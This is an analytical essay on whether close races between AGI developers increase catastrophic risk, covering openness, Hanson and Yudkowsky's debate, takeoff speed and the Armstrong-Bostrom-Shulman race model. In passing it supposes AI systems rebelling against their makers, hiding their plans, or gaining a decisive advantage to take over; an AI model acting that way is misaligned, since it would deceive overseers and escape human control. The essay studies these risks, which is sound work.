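# Whether a close race between AGI developers lowers catastrophic risk, and how open publication changes the race

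## What a race between AI developers is, and what closeness and openness mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. How carefully these companies work depends partly on their competitors, but researchers disagree about whether a close race makes them more or less careful. Some expect the most danger when rivals are nearly level, while others expect it when one company has a real chance of getting far ahead. Publication complicates the dispute because releasing research or models changes how far ahead a company is.

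The kind of AI race that matters for this dispute is a competition in which developers can build AGI sooner by spending less on safety. A reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that a race is winner-take-all, meaning the first team gets all or most of the benefit. It is better to leave that out of the definition, because how much the first team gets is also disputed.

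People can also hurry when hurrying doesn't benefit them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where every prize is for checkers. They are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, companies' rush to build AI doesn't prove that rushing serves even their selfish interests. A developer's claim that "we must take this risk because it's a race" holds only if the incentives are those of a race, and other developers' haste doesn't establish that they are.

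### Speed, safety and a danger that everyone shares

Safety work competes with faster development for chips, staff and time. In the economist Li Gan's model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a laboratory divides one stock of chips between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition pulls researchers away from safety and towards capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

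*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model borrowed from Joe Carlsmith. At any moment, a developer knows how to handle AI safely up to some level of capability, and its own AI has reached some level. The situation is safe while the level reached stays below the level the developer can handle. When tests show that it is about to rise above that, someone has to hold back, and a developer who won't do so gets little from the tests.

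Slower development is not automatically safer, though. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger system, whose properties nobody knows yet, from the danger of keeping a system of a given strength in use, which accumulates each month. Delay gives safety research time to reduce both dangers, but it also adds months of exposure. In Gan's calibration, going slowly would increase risk if safety research produced nothing. The usual case for caution therefore depends on people learning something useful during the delay.

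A catastrophe is a shared hazard because it harms every developer and the public, whoever causes it. A developer can still take too little care, even though a catastrophe would ruin it too, because it bears only part of the harm it risks. If one of three equal developers speeds up, it keeps everything it gains by arriving earlier but bears only a third of the loss that the added danger imposes on the three of them. In Gan's model, it ignores the public's loss entirely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a similar diagnosis from Jason Matheny, who classed extinction risks as market failures because a person who invests in reducing them sees no noticeable benefit.

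*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) extends the argument with a model in which two players each decide when to deploy AGI, and a disaster harms both equally, whichever one deploys. When a player compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, the harm from a disaster is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. In this model, a bigger potential disaster therefore doesn't slow the players down.

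The result depends heavily on its assumptions, above all that the rival will continue regardless. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that can stop and see each other stop, and finds that when the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. The paper cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a leader can even find it worthwhile to pause alone until safety research or the rival catches up. They add that firms would find restraint easier if they put any weight on the public's losses. A shared hazard therefore encourages too little care, but how strongly it does so depends on what each developer expects the others to do.

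### Three things that "close" can mean

Someone who calls a race close may be referring to the number of rivals, the distance between them, or the difference between the winner's reward and the runner-up's. These can vary independently, and much of the disagreement about close races comes from confusing them.

The number of rivals matters partly because one reckless developer is enough to cause a shared catastrophe. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), reasons that if enough developers are near the state of the art, at least one will be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Large groups also find it harder to agree on restraint. Both points depend little on whether the top two developers are a week or a year apart.

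The lead is how far the most advanced developer is ahead of the second, in time or in capability. A close race is one with a small lead, however many developers are competing. Outsiders cannot measure leads well because they compare released models, and the leading companies have more capable systems in-house, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The first developer's advantage over the rest is even harder to observe. The prize could be winner-take-all, going entirely to the first developer however narrow the win, or everyone who finishes could do about equally well. Gan's model covers the cases in between with a parameter, κ (kappa), that measures how decisive an early arrival is. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize, against any one rival, by *e*<sup>κ</sup>. If κ is zero, the prize is awarded at random, regardless of arrival dates,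 and if κ is very large, the first to arrive is nearly certain to win. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

The size of the prize is a separate setting. In Gan's baseline, the winner ends up with four times as much as each of the others, who still have a business. People seem to take more risks in contests with a larger gap between what the winner and the others get. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found this.

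### Two intuitions and a small example

A developer with a large enough lead can take precautions without being overtaken. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test, and that engineers can only start on once the rest of the system works. A developer a year ahead can stop to do this work and keep its lead, but one a month ahead would lose the lead, perhaps to a less careful developer. The same goes for a safeguard that reduces performance, such as one that makes the system run a hundred times slower. The best-known formal model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports this view, since the leader in the model takes less care as its lead shrinks.

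But slack only helps a developer who would otherwise hurry, and a developer who gains little by being first has little reason to hurry or take risks. If rivals are so evenly matched that the first to build AGI would have to share the market and the power within weeks, skipping tests to get there a few weeks sooner gains a developer little. People credit the economist Robin Hanson with the view that small leads make developers less reckless.

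Either intuition can be right, depending on how the prize is divided. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are racing, and Birch will launch a safe system on a fixed date. Alder is ahead and must decide whether to run safety tests that take five months. If it skips them, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Alder's lead is the number of months before Birch that it would launch if it skipped the tests. The table shows Alder's average payoff under two rules for dividing a prize of 100.

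| Rule for the prize | Alder's choice | Lead of 8 months | Lead of 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is first takes 100 | Run the tests | **100** | 0 |
| Whoever is first takes 100 | Skip the tests | 80 | **80** |
| First takes 100 only if at least 6 months ahead at launch; otherwise 50 each | Run the tests | 50 | **50** |
| First takes 100 only if at least 6 months ahead at launch; otherwise 50 each | Skip the tests | **80** | 40 |

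Under winner-take-all, the long lead makes Alder careful. It can spend five months on tests, still launch three months before Birch, and collect the full 100. With a two-month lead, Alder would launch after Birch and collect nothing if it ran the tests, so it skips them.

If the whole prize instead goes only to a developer with a commanding margin of six months, Alder's choices reverse. With the short lead, it cannot get six months ahead whatever it does, so skipping the tests would only add a one-in-five chance of ruin to a payoff of 50, and it runs them. With the eight-month lead, running the tests would leave it less than six months ahead, so it skips them. A close race therefore makes Alder skip the tests under the first rule and run them under this one, although the developers, tests and danger are the same.

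Alder becomes careful again once its lead reaches eleven months, because it can then run the tests and still launch at least six months ahead. Under the second rule, the dangerous leads are therefore those from six months up to eleven, where Alder can launch that far ahead only by skipping the tests.

The example is crude in two ways that matter. First, under winner-take-all, Alder values a safe win by Birch at zero, the same as a catastrophe. If Alder valued that outcome at 85, it would run the tests even with a two-month lead, because 85 is more than 80. Second, Birch's launch carries no risk of catastrophe. If it carried its own 20% risk, whatever Alder did, every figure in the table would fall by a fifth and Alder's choices would stay the same, which is a small-scale case of Tan's cancellation.

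### Fast and slow takeoff

Which rule is closer to the truth depends a good deal on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, a post about the book, lists decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers a chance to test gradually stronger systems.

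More recent work tends to define the takeoff period by milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan starts the period when machine-learning engineering is automated and ends it when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the scenario used in Gan's model, this takes 18 months at full speed.

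Progress in that scenario speeds up so much that the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival on the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. So a lead of a few months can be large in capability, and might become decisive, meaning big enough to let its holder overrule all rivals. Nobody knows whether so short a lead could do that, but developers may act on the fear that it could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that worry about a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

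### Kinds of openness

Openness means publishing some part of AI work, and its effect on competitors depends heavily on which part is published. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, divides what can be published into technical information, such as papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines.

A research paper explains an idea, but a rival still has to implement it. Source code saves the rival much of that work. Publishing the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, gives away the finished product. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Such a model is often not "open source", though it is commonly called that, because its developer has withheld the training code and data. *Reimagining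 Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for releases that include everything an outsider needs to reproduce the system. A competitor with only the weights can use or adapt the model but may not know how to build the next one.

All of these tend to shrink leads and increase the number of developers near the front. Bostrom notes that if everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences between developers are mostly in computing power and data.

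Publishing safety methods, by contrast, makes it easier for every developer to be careful. Bostrom thinks it is plainly good, as long as it doesn't give away much else. Openness about capabilities, meaning what a developer's systems can do and what it expects them to do soon, lets governments and the public prepare, but it also shows rivals where they stand and could make them hurry. Openness about plans and goals can make winning matter less, because a developer that believes it will share in the benefits of a rival's success has less to lose by coming second, and so less reason to put speed before safety. This works only if the rival's promise to share is hard to withdraw. Bostrom points out that a developer that stays free to stop publishing at the critical moment has not committed itself to sharing anything.

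Timing matters as well as content. A laboratory that publishes every finding six months late, in Gan's terms, still has a six-month head start.

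## Hanson's argument that small leads weaken the incentive to race

Hanson, a professor at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that no single AI project is likely to get far ahead of the rest. His main opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected one AI to improve itself so fast that it could overpower the world, a scenario they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their long series of blog posts on the question, along with many of the comments. Most of the debate is about whether large leads are likely, and much less of it is about how leads affect behaviour. Readers therefore have to piece together the claim that people now credit to Hanson, that developers with small leads have little reason to cut corners.

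### What Hanson wrote in 2008

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw the potential of computers long before most people and deliberately built tools for building better tools. He still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. One failed project is weak evidence, but it shows that a team can have the right idea years early and still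 fail to widen its lead.

Hanson's "Friendliness Factors" lists what determines how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins help with later ones, or if whoever takes a resource first can easily defend it. It narrows if competitors need each other's products, share standards, or can find out what the others are doing and copy the best. With more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but the average by more. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than some earlier innovations, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. He advised anyone who feared that one competitor would dominate to promote whatever narrows the gap.

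That is in effect an argument for openness, though he made it to prevent domination and said nothing there about carelessness. He came closest to discussing incentives when he remarked that competitors have more reason to fear that a round will be their last if the gaps are large. Hanson didn't say so, but a firm with that fear presumably hurries.

"Total Tech Wars" is about how fear of a rival's total victory leads people to race. Hanson was answering a scenario in which the first country to run human minds on computers gains so much within hours that it can't safely trust anyone. He used "total war" to mean a conflict in which each side believes the other will accept nothing short of total victory, so it shares nothing, tolerates little dissent and puts everything into winning. People can describe the contest over any big technology as a total war, and those who do will conclude that they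 must race to get it first.

The belief can also be self-fulfilling, because a group that expects a total war hoards its technology and hurries, which gives its rivals good reason to do the same. Hanson therefore asked people not to talk about new technologies as wars without strong evidence, and not to treat such talk from others as proof of their intentions. He also pointed to a long record of wasteful government projects that officials had justified as necessary to win a technological race. He thought governments overestimate both the advantage of moving first and the harm they suffer when others dominate a technology. If he is right, some of the hurry is a mistake, as with Grace's chess players.

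Two later posts discuss how much care projects would take. In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson separated the danger that the winners will treat the losers badly from the danger that an AI will rebel against its makers. To reduce the first danger, he suggested that projects merge, share information or buy shares in each other. He had in mind the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who lend to the warring nations of the First World War, and a player whose nation is threatened can buy control of the attacker instead of fighting. He thought projects had reasonably strong incentives to avoid building rebellious AIs. He conceded that these incentives might be too weak for extremely destructive AIs, because a project could keep a larger share of the gains from success than it bore of the losses from failure.

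In "Wrapping Up", Hanson expected developers and their insurers to test for ways an AI could hurt people, and to slow development as needed. Developers who worried about someone else succeeding first could exchange shares or information.

Hanson argued that leads would probably be small, that people exaggerate what the winner gets, and that developers who fear harm will slow down. A natural inference is that a small lead gives a developer little reason to skimp on safety, but Hanson did not write this in any of these posts.

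### The steps, and a complication

Hanson argued that AI progress comes in many small pieces, and that developers copy, buy or trade for most of the pieces that others produce, so leads stay small. A developer with a small lead earns only a little more than the next one, so it gains little by skimping on safety to be first. Hanson defended the claims about small pieces, copying and small leads at length, but he said much less about how a developer's earnings depend on its lead, which is the weakest part of the argument.

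A simple inequality shows the difficulty. Suppose that skipping a safety test raises a developer's chance of coming first by *p*, and that coming first is worth *G* more to it than coming second. Skipping the test also adds *r* to the probability of a catastrophe, in which the developer would lose *L*. Ignoring smaller effects, it skips the test if

*p* × *G* > *r* × *L*

Hanson's reasoning implies that a close race makes *G* small, but it also tends to make *p* large, because a few weeks often change who wins when two developers are level and rarely do when one is far ahead.

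Suppose *r* is 5 percentage points and *L* is 60, so that skipping the test gives the developer an expected loss of 3. Against a distant rival, *p* might be 5 points and *G* might be 80, so the developer expects to gain 4 by skipping, and it skips. If the rival catches up and *p* rises to 40 points, the developer will run the test only if *G* falls below 7.5, which is less than a tenth of what it was. The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument works only if, as a race tightens, the winner's advantage shrinks faster than the added chance of winning from saving a few weeks grows.

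Hanson's other suggestions fit into the same inequality. Developers that own shares in each other have a smaller *G*. Liability for harm to others increases *L*. Talk of total war makes the people in charge think *G* is larger, whatever its real size.

Small leads could also reduce danger without making anyone more careful, and Hanson put more weight on this in his later writing. In the blog post *AI Risk Again* (Hanson, 2023), he compared future AI ventures to today's large organisations, whose leaders take some advantage of owners and customers, though competition keeps this tolerable. He expected some AI ventures to occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thought humanity as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the world economy.

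This argument is a good one for failures that stay inside one organisation. It doesn't apply to a shared hazard, such as an AI-designed disease, which would spread just as well from a developer with 1% of the market as from one with 90%. Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would restrain one another.

### Are the pieces small, and do rivals get them?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson gave evidence that innovation comes mostly in small pieces and is not very "lumpy", meaning concentrated in a few large jumps. He said citations are distributed among papers in much the same way in every field, with the few most-cited papers accounting for a relatively small share of the total. He also pointed to the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Its speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps were a small fraction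 of the total gain. Even a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which spreads out its effect.

Hanson admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, was a lump. But it was about as large as other lumps in the previous 70 years of computing, so he saw no reason to expect anything different from AI.

Citations are a weak measure here because they record how much attention a paper got, not how much it improved anything. Locomotives are a better measure, but their record shows the whole industry's progress without showing how far apart the manufacturers were. If one company had built every record-breaking locomotive and its rivals had always been ten years behind, the graph would look the same. Smooth progress therefore implies small leads only if rivals keep acquiring the leader's improvements.

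Hanson discussed copying in a conversation with foundation staff, summarised in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016). He said that in prehistory an innovation sometimes gave one group a decisive advantage. Early humans gained one over other species, which could neither copy them nor trade for the benefits. Since then, innovators have usually gained a significant advantage but not a decisive one, as with farming and industry. Europeans were better at producing new knowledge during the Industrial Revolution, but their innovations spread because they needed to trade with the rest of the world. He concluded that an AI could get a decisive lead only if it needed no cooperation or trade with anyone, which he thought unlikely.

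The Industrial Revolution, however, fits poorly with the argument about racing. Industrial methods took generations to spread across the world, and in the meantime European states conquered a large part of it. Their advantage may not have been decisive in Hanson's sense, but it was still a large prize.

The same is true of his business example. Google's software, he said, gave it a significant advantage within its industry but a small one relative to the world economy. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky, who feared that one project would overpower everybody. But an executive who hopes to dominate the AI industry as Google dominated search already has plenty of reason to hurry, because the incentive to race depends on how much better the leader does than the runner-up. Hanson's evidence is much stronger against the fear of world takeover, which concerns the leader's size relative to the whole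 world, than against the incentive to race.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a similar gap, because its argument applies to governments but not to companies. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but electricity didn't change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country has it today. If AI is "only" as important as electricity or cars, governments have little reason to fear coming second. Companies still have a strong reason to race, because they could get as rich as Edison. Hanson himself didn't wholly dismiss leads. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he called AI's promise of wealth good news especially for the United States and its allies, because of their "commanding AI lead".

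### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought the phrase "total tech war" was inflammatory, and also inaccurate because the first developer could take everything without any fighting. He argued that AI was winner-take-all by nature, not because people described it that way, and that avoiding this would take special effort, if it was possible at all.

Yudkowsky explained his reasons by describing three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, no developer can take everything, even if all of them keep their work secret. In a somewhat steep one, a developer can pull ahead through compound growth if nobody shares, but sharing keeps the leader's portion small. In a landscape with cliffs, one discovery can enable its finder to take over the world, however much everyone had shared before. Something similar happens if progress is hard to share, or if a developer can secretly save up advances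 while reading everyone else's. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably somewhat steep and that AI had cliffs. He added that believing in a total war can bring one about only in a somewhat steep landscape.

Whether publication helps depends on how much advantage a small lead gives. If it gives only a small advantage, developers don't need publication to prevent domination. If it gives a somewhat larger one, publication can keep many developers equal where one would otherwise rule the rest. If a single discovery is enough to take over, publishing everything short of it only brings more developers within reach of that discovery and gives each of them a reason to get there first.

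Hanson answered that any technology can look winner-take-all to people who expect others to see it that way, so Yudkowsky needed a very good additional argument that AI was special. Hanson said he hadn't seen one. Yudkowsky's argument was that an AI could redesign itself. People have improved their tools for centuries with brains that stayed the same, but an AI could use each improvement to get better at finding the next. It might also seize a lot of computing power at once, for example by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet.

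Hanson replied that economists know many loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another. Cheaper transport, for instance, allows more specialised industries, which in turn improve transport. Growth nevertheless stays roughly steady most of the time, partly because people pick the easiest improvements first. If an AI project found twenty deep insights in a row and each made its system twice as effective, the system would become about a million times as effective. Hanson thought that even this would be nowhere near enough to take a project from unnoticed to ruling the world. A company needs far less to pull ahead in a race with other companies. Three or four such insights, kept secret, would put it eight or sixteen times ahead of the next company.

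Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AIs could trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that systems with different designs would store knowledge in forms too different to exchange, so each would have to learn almost everything for itself. In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that incompatible designs were typical of visionaries and academics, who have little interest in compatibility. He argued that commercial software is under much more pressure to follow common standards, and that groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch.

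Finally, Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could stay level with each other and still leave people far behind. All of them would then benefit from excluding humans from the system. Hanson thought that AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. But membership in an economy usually depends on having something to offer. Horses were a large part of transport until engines replaced them, and they didn't benefit from the economy's later growth. Unlike horses, humans would start out owning property, but near-equality between AI companies wouldn't by itself protect it.

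### Small steps taken quickly

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the *AI Futures Model*, challenged the idea that a gradual takeoff rules out a decisive lead. He connected this idea with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but it is very close to Hanson's view. On this view, AI will grow continuously across many projects, as industry did, and trade and theft will spread the technology. Other projects will always be only slightly weaker than the leader, and coalitions will form to balance it.

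In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo defined a soft takeoff as roughly an industrial revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a project could get between 0.3 and 3 years ahead in such a takeoff by hoarding some of its innovations, and that this might be enough for a decisive advantage. Three years at ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, or about four months at a hundred times, equals thirty years at the original speed. A country thirty years ahead of its enemies in weapons and industry would be very hard to resist.

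Hanson's own forecasts make this easier to believe. In *AI Risk Again*, he expected a transition of roughly ten years, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. At today's rate, a six-month lead amounts to about 2% of economic growth. If the economy doubled every three months, the same lead would amount to a fourfold increase. AI capability need not grow at the same rate as the economy, but a short lead can clearly contain very many small steps. Hanson's evidence is almost entirely about the size of the steps, not their speed.

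Copying may speed up too. If information leaks ten or more times faster than before, Kokotajlo's case fails because the followers also catch up faster. He wrote in the review that one of the key arguments in the 2019 post was "importantly flawed", and he offered an improved version. A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff is a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

The size of the lead therefore depends on how fast knowledge spreads compared with how fast the leader advances. Prompt publication keeps rivals close behind even in a very fast takeoff, whereas under secrecy they have to rely on leaks, theft, departing staff and their own rediscoveries.

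Trade gives less protection than Hanson suggested in 2016. A company can buy the chips and outside software it needs without revealing its own discoveries, much as UberTool planned to do. But it would run out of money quickly if it refused to sell its best products, so it could hold them back only as long as its investors were willing to wait.

Hanson's picture of innovations spreading among many organisations may also fit AI badly. Kokotajlo imagined a future with one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, as Rodriguez reports in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. What one copy learned could spread almost at once to every other copy in the same company without reaching anyone outside it.

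### Who pays for carelessness

Even if the winner's advantage is small, developers will be careful only if carelessness harms them, and Hanson thinks it usually does. In the Quillette essay, he described many organisations supplying many AIs, with "many similarly able competitors" in each area. If an AI behaves badly, the organisation that made it and the customers who use it suffer most of the harm, so both have good reason to test and monitor it. Customers can also leave for a competitor, which they can't do if one company is far ahead. This argument is persuasive for ordinary faults, since a company whose AI deletes customers' files will lose customers.

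It is much less so for a shared hazard, as Hanson accepted in principle. In 2008 he compared AI developers to pit bull owners, who he said should be allowed to keep their dogs only if they can pay for the damage the dogs might do. In 2023 he proposed extending liability law to AI failures that might hurt outsiders more than the AI's makers, and perhaps requiring insurance.

Because no court can collect damages after an extinction, Hanson proposes making developers pay for near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, and charging more the closer the miss. He expects many near misses for every real disaster, so he reasons that developers who want to avoid the fines would also avoid the disaster.

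*Foom Liability*, a response to this proposal, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories worldwide to insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author initially thought Hanson's idea amounted to a near-total ban on AGI, but later preferred it to any likely pause or ban. Insurers would have a financial reason to study the risks closely. Even $100 billion is tiny next to the harm of a global catastrophe, though, so most of the deterrence would have to come from liability for the near misses. Hanson's argument depends on careless developers paying for the harm they cause, which would require legislation in the case of a catastrophe.

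Incentives also don't prevent honest misjudgement. Hanson thought that projects would lose control of their AI mainly by overestimating how much control they had. He attributed this problem to the few most overconfident project leaders. A leader who is certain that a dangerous system is safe will skip the tests even for a small gain, and a crowded race is more likely to include such a leader, much as Bostrom feared. Some formal work also finds that crowding makes races more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, for example, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

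Yudkowsky doubted that slower development would help much. He thought that testing a weak AI reveals little about how it will behave once it is far stronger, and that safety needed new mathematics. Hanson asked why developers couldn't monitor AIs as they passed through near-human levels and slow down when necessary. If Yudkowsky is right, a developer with no reason to hurry would have no good way to use the extra time. The closeness of the race would then have little effect on safety, whether it raised or lowered it.

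### Hanson's forecasts and AI progress up to 2026

In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Researchers asked for a date tended to say 40 or 50 years, but he put more trust in what experienced researchers said about the past twenty years in their own specialities, where they remembered all the obstacles nobody had overcome. In 2023 he still expected the AI transition "in the next few centuries". He also thought the new chatbots were especially unlike the broadly capable agents people feared, which improve themselves and hide their intentions.

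These forecasts are out of date. Developers run language models as agents that carry out long tasks, and use them to help build the next models. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. That may be too early, but a century is no longer a reasonable central guess.

Hanson's 2008 predictions about how AI would work were partly right. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, but companies have since got remarkably far by training fairly general architectures on enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky, who said at the time that he was "emphatically" not using neural networks, didn't foresee this either. Hanson was right that AI would need a vast amount of content inherited from human culture and that developers would converge on similar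 designs. The convergence matters more for racing than the dates do, because developers with similar designs can copy one another easily.

The argument that small leads weaken the incentive to race doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Whether it comes in 2028 or 2128, AGI could be built from small pieces that rivals could copy. Hanson's mistake about dates does weaken his method somewhat, since he predicted small leads much as he predicted slow progress, by assuming that AI would resemble earlier technologies. The mistake also undercuts his advice to wait. In 2019 he compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war, and he thought people should tackle such problems once they had concrete systems to study, which they now have.

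The race argument depends far more on how long the transition takes than on when it happens. Hanson expected it to take about ten years, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal that an AI's goals had gone wrong. Over that period, a developer that spends two months on safety tests can hope to make up the lost time. In Gan's 18-month scenario, where half of the progress comes in the last three months, the same delay could make the developer lose the race.

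## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, in which a small lead means less safety

Hanson's argument depends on the winner's advantage shrinking as a race tightens. In the best-known formal model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the advantage stays the same, and a small lead makes the leader reckless. Several later models build on this one.

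### The rules of the race

In the model, teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

Precautions therefore reduce a team's speed at a fixed rate, and complete safety uses up one unit of capability. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, two teams typically differ by a few units, so dropping every precaution will rarely change which team wins. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by being slightly less careful.

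The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because only the winner's AI gets built. The winner values its own success at 1, and the other teams value it at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity measures how much worse a team thinks a rival's safe victory is than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity even if it admires its competitor.

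Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that teams might reach one gradually, each giving up a little safety in response to the others.

### Why safety equals the lead divided by enmity

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, since it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to a loser. The second team is content to stay behind if

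(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake it. That level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*. Teams further back have more ground to make up, so they are less tempted than the second team.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it. Staying behind is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it has nothing to gain by cutting safety. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind.

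With a lead of 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the probability of disaster rises from 40% to 90%, even though the teams are no more averse to losing than before. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

Small leads are dangerous in this model because of the choice the second team faces. If it overtakes the leader, it gains *e* × *s*, the amount by which it prefers its own success to the leader's, and gives up Δ in safety. As the lead shrinks, the second team has to give up less safety to overtake, but its gain at any given level of safety stays the same. The leader therefore has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. The most capable team still builds the AI, as it would have if every team had been completely safe.

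### More teams, and what they know

If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team. When *n* teams have random capabilities, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1). That is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the average risk of disaster rises from 2/3 to 5/6.

The number of teams affects safety in this model only because more teams tend to produce a smaller lead. For a given lead, the formula for safety doesn't include the number of teams, so a lead of 0.1 over one rival is as dangerous as a lead of 0.1 over nineteen. Bostrom later worried that a larger group is more likely to include somebody reckless, but that can't happen in this model because every team has the same enmity and judges the danger correctly.

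Leads are larger when skill matters more. With μ at 4 instead of 1 and enmity still at 1, the risk is about 23% with two teams and 45% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also analyse a no-information case, in which teams don't even know their own capability. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that reduces its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it adds risk in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when every team chooses a safety level of μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

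In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e* × *n* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. The table gives the average risk of disaster in each case when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams |
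|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

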